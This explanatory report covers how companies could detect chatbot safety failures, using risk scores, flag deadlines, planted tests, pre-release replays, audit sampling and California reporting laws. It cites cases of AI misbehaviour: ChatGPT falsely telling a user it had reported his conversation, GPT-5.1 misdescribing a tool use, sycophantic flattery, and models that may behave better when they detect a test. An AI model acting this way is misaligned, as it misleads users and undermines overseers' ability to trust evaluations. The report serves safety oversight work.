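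An earlier promise by xAI had also proved too narrow. In May 2025 @Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said that staff would no longer be able to edit it without review. Reviewing staff edits does not stop software from automatically adding old lines to the prompt, which xAI says happened in July. In her August letter, Lim promised "comprehensive pre-deployment safeguards", but Grok's new image tools still led to large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people that winter.

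## Monitoring that would catch these failures earlier

Anyone on X could read @Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and xAI's staff noticed them the same morning. Most chatbot conversations are private, so a failure can continue for months unless the company looks for it or a user complains. A company can search users' conversations for signs of danger or test whether its safeguards are working. Testing is usually cheaper and raises fewer privacy objections, but it can't be used to identify users who need help.

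### Risk scores for conversations and accounts

Scoring whole conversations is most useful for dangers that build up slowly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming that the intelligence services were following them. In most groups of such conversations, the risk grew as the exchange went on. Risk was also higher when users were emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it, so a monitor could treat both as early signs.

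OpenAI has built a limited version of this into ChatGPT, using safety summaries that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in deliberately difficult tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to others. In tests across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. These are relative gains, and OpenAI gave no starting rates.

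The summaries change ChatGPT's replies, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as a way to alert reviewers. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, and a banned user who opens a new account, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did, presumably starts without any.

### Checking that each flag led to an action

A much simpler check needs no new classifier. Software gives each serious flag a number and a deadline, and every morning it lists the flags that have no recorded outcome. The outcome could be an alert to a parent, a referral, a reviewer's decision to dismiss the case, or an automatic step such as switching to a safer model, which OpenAI said in October 2025 it was doing for sensitive conversations. The company can track how many serious flags miss their deadline and how long the others wait. If the figures in the Raine complaint match what OpenAI's live system recorded, Adam's account would have been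 on such a list week after week.

This check misses every message that no classifier flagged. It also counts a case as finished even when the decision was bad, so OpenAI's ban on Van Rootselaar would have passed. Overworked staff can clear the list by dismissing everything on it, so somebody else should reread a sample of the dismissals.

### Planted conversations

Staff can also write test conversations with a known correct outcome and send them every day through the app, website, API and any other version. A message from an invented user in crisis should bring up a helpline panel, and a request to speak to a person should create a case in the queue. These tests show whether a safeguard is present and connected in each version. If xAI had asked all three versions of Grok for the same forbidden edit of a consenting adult's photograph on 8 January, it would have seen that two had no block.

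A safeguard that works only some of the time, like the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, needs more than one test run a day. If a banner appears 80% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of catching a failure, while 14 runs have a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁴).

The scripts also need to vary. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, turned 106 scenarios into 983 variants and ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots. A script that ends after the first answer would miss this increase. Telling the chatbots that their users were teenagers reduced failures but didn't eliminate them.

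Planted conversations test only for harms that somebody has thought of. They can also make a chatbot look safer than it is if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

To reduce both problems, OpenAI now tests new models on past conversations before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader estimates how often the new replies go wrong. After the release, OpenAI measures how often the same failures occur in real use and compares that rate with the estimate.

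OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4, it registered its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across all the releases it studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction was about 15 or 7. Some predictions were much further off. The models also seemed unable to tell a replay from real use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, while it recognised almost all conventional tests.

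This method could probably have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but only if the grader had been looking for it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of failure that OpenAI tracks, including emotional reliance, self-harm and lying about tools, but not sycophancy. Lying about tools is close to what ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks it had reported his conversation. OpenAI also searches the replays for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that doing so would have caught the only new kind it identified in those releases, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

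A replay tests one reply at a time, so it can't show a new model gradually leading someone into a delusion over three weeks. OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Much of the replay's error came from differences between it and the live product. @Grok had a similar difference, because its live system added old instructions that a test with the intended prompt would not have included. A company therefore has to test the full text that reaches the model, and repeat the test after the change goes live.

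### Company rules, handoffs and complaints

For a support bot, a company can keep a list of its current rules, write several customer questions about each, and put them to the bot again whenever a rule changes. That should have caught Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares. It would probably have missed Cursor's invented login rule, because the questions cover only rules that exist. To find invented rules, staff have to run a grounding check on the bot's answers to real customers. A similar set of test questions could cover voting deadlines, if somebody keeps the official answers up to date.

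To monitor handoffs, the company counts how many customers asked for a person, how many reached one, how long they waited and how many returned with the same problem. Average wait times can be misleading. If 95 callers wait one minute and five wait an hour, the average is under four minutes. The counts also miss customers who give up without asking, and a conversation with an agent who can't help counts as a success unless the company records the result.

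Complaints are most useful for faults users can see, such as Cursor's false rule, and less useful for harms that feel pleasant, like flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies also have to sort complaints by severity, or a report of psychological harm may get the same reply as a question about settings.

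### How many chats auditors have to read

Auditors can read a random sample of unflagged chats to look for failures that the classifiers missed. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of chats, the chance that *n* random chats contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if auditors read *n* chats and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The same calculation gives the sample they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

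| Failure rate | Random chats needed | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 25,000 hours is about 12 years of work for one person. Even then, finding a single failure leaves the true rate very uncertain, because one failure in 300,000 chats is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000.

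An audit can find no missed cases even when a classifier misses many. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 1,000 dangerous chats out of a million, and auditors read 3,000 of the unflagged chats without finding another. The upper limit on the share of unflagged chats that are dangerous is 0.1%, or about 1,000 chats, so the classifier's recall could be as low as 50%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the auditors would have to read about 27,000 unflagged chats and find no dangerous ones.

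A language model can screen the sampled chats before staff read any. If it wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000, staff will have about 300 false alarms to check in a sample of 300,000, which takes 25 hours. But if the model detects only half of the real failures, the sample has to be twice as large to have the same chance of finding one.

### Why audits should concentrate on risky groups

Failures are more common in some kinds of chats than in others. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so auditors who sampled purely at random would spend much of their time on chats that rarely carry these risks.

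Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 chats, and 90% of the failures fall in the 1% of chats that mention a personal crisis, a medicine or a weapon. Within that group the rate is about 1 in 1,100, so auditors need to review only about 3,300 of these chats for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. To estimate the overall rate, they weight each group's result by its share of all chats.

Auditors still have to sample the other 99%, because the group's definition may be wrong. In this example the failure rate there is about one in a million, and 10,000 chats without a failure would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A sample of that size can reveal a common problem nobody expected, such as flattery, but not a rare one. Auditors should also read some accounts in full, since a random sample of chats will seldom include two from the same person.

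### Analysing conversations without reading them

Anthropic has published the most results from large-scale monitoring in which people don't read the conversations. It uses a tool now called Anthropic Insights, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced as Clio. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, software groups the answers, and researchers see only the groups and percentages.

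In 2025, Anthropic used the tool to study emotional conversations, starting from about 4.5 million chats. Users typically became more positive as these conversations went on, which is encouraging, but someone whose delusion Claude was confirming might also sound more positive.

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm more directly in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) showed evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers regard that last figure as a minimum, because people don't always come back to tell Claude what happened.

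More than 95% of the automatic ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a severe case could be rated moderate with an error of just one level. An earlier screening step also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The researchers also found that, among conversations users had submitted as feedback, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude or its users had changed. Replaying the same conversations with an older and a newer model could help separate these two explanations.

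In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, run studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The groups studied work, feelings and productivity, so their results don't show how often Claude's safeguards fail.

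Even with a perfect version of this analysis, a company could know that one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user without knowing which user to help.

### What might have caught each case

The table matches the earlier cases to the signals that existed at the time. A dagger (†) marks an inference. Only the Arizona row describes a check that somebody is known to have run.

| Case | Signal that existed | Check that could have caught it | How much earlier |
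|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Self-harm flags, as his parents allege | Account score and a deadline for acting on flags† | 20 days before his death, when he reported his first attempt† |
| Grok's sexualised images | No effective block when the "Edit Image" button appeared | Planted edits in all three versions† | About two weeks before the first block† |
| Air Canada | A policy page that contradicted the bot | Test questions about each rule† | About three months before the airline acknowledged the error† |
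| Cursor | No policy behind the bot's answer | Holding back any rule without a source† | Before the first email† |
| Arizona ballot deadline | The current state rule | Test questions compared with official rules | About five months before the election |
| ChatGPT Health | Emergencies rated too low in written cases | The same cases, run before launch† | Before the January announcement† |
| Allan Brooks | Weeks of flattery, then reports that didn't exist | Conversation score; comparing claims with the log of actions† | Up to three weeks for the flattery, hours for the false reports† |
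| Commonwealth Bank | Rising calls and overtime, according to the union | Call volumes and waiting times† | About a month before it reversed the job cuts† |
| Tumbler Ridge | A flag and a ban in June 2025 | Rechecking old bans under the looser criteria† | Possibly months before the attack† |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Testers' unease | A sycophancy test before launch† | At least three days before the withdrawal† |
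| @Grok's antisemitic posts | Old instructions in the live prompt | Comparing the live prompt with the approved one† | Up to 16 hours† |

The table makes detection look easier than it was, because it starts from cases that went wrong. An account score that flagged Adam Raine in March 2025 would also have flagged many people who would never have attempted suicide. Comparing the live prompt with the approved one should produce very few false alarms, and each would waste an engineer's time but not expose anyone's private life, so companies have little excuse for not running such checks.

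### The privacy cost of human reading

Audits and account scores are harder to justify because they require a company to examine private conversations. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, to improve the model. The contractors summarise what the user wants and rate several possible replies. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

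The contractors don't see usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which can include where they live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that contractors at Meta said they had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them on how to handle it.

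Project Lily's guide tells contractors to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. The project also suggests that a large audit is feasible. If 300 contractors each read 50 chats a day, they would get through 300,000 in 20 working days, though the chats they read may not be a random sample. Removing names from the chats protects users but makes it harder to help one who is in danger.

Keeping conversations for longer creates another risk, because a company could face legal demands for the records it keeps to monitor accounts. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a legal dispute. Deleting records sooner reduces that risk but also shortens the period over which a monitor can notice someone getting worse.

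Monitoring can also make its own results harder to interpret, because users may hold back if they think strangers could read their chats. Flags would then fall even though the danger hasn't. Companies can partly check for this by planting test conversations. If the classifier still catches those while flags from real users decline, it probably hasn't broken, and the company should ask whether users have stopped confiding. There is little public evidence on how many people hold back because of monitoring.

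### Incident databases and outside tests

The AI Incident Database collects news reports and groups them by event. Its entry on Tumbler Ridge, Incident 1375, has 44 reports. The database helps researchers find similar failures at different companies, but it only covers harms that somebody has made public. The number of reports reflects press interest more than how often a failure occurs.

According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), Van Rootselaar had created a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall, and local police had been to her home after she started a fire. A monitor that covered only her ChatGPT account would have missed both unless she mentioned them in her chats.

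Independent testers can find problems before anyone is harmed, but they usually lack real conversations to test with. Sheahan and Carroll tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them. For three of the models, the failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of those in real use.

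The result is promising for ordinary chats, but WildChat is much less suitable for cases like Adam Raine's or Allan Brooks's. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people who knew they were sharing their chats may have left out their most sensitive problems. The predictions were also much worse for failures involving tools and longer tasks.

### What California will require companies to report

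Companies disclose little about safeguard failures voluntarily. The main figures on OpenAI's transparency page include no count of self-harm flags or failed handoffs. California will soon require somewhat more:

| Source | What becomes public | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report | Its methods for detecting violence, with some data | Early 2027 |
| SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals shown to users, and the company's suicide protocols | Yearly from 1 July 2027 |
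| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Child safety policy | From 1 July 2027 |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Summary of an independent audit | First audits due by 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law would not apply to Air Canada's or Cursor's. Companies must report their crisis referrals for the previous calendar year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data.

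A count of referrals is hard to interpret alone. A high number could mean that many users are at risk, that the threshold is low, or that the chatbot is popular. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or how many people in crisis got no referral. If companies also reported the share of test messages simulating a crisis that triggered a referral, the office could compare their safeguards much more fairly.

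Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, goes further for children. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps (*Adam's Law*, 2026). From July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified one. The law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). This would probably cover an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, and perhaps a change of instructions like xAI's, though companies may dispute which changes are material.

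The law also requires companies to provide a public channel for reporting incidents to them, and the attorney general must open another by January 2028. By default, children's chatbots may not use past conversations in new ones, but the law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so companies can still monitor risk across a child's conversations.

The audits will give the public limited information. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Other companies must publish a high-level summary within 90 days of receiving the auditor's report, but they keep the full report. The attorney general can obtain a copy for cause and must keep it confidential.
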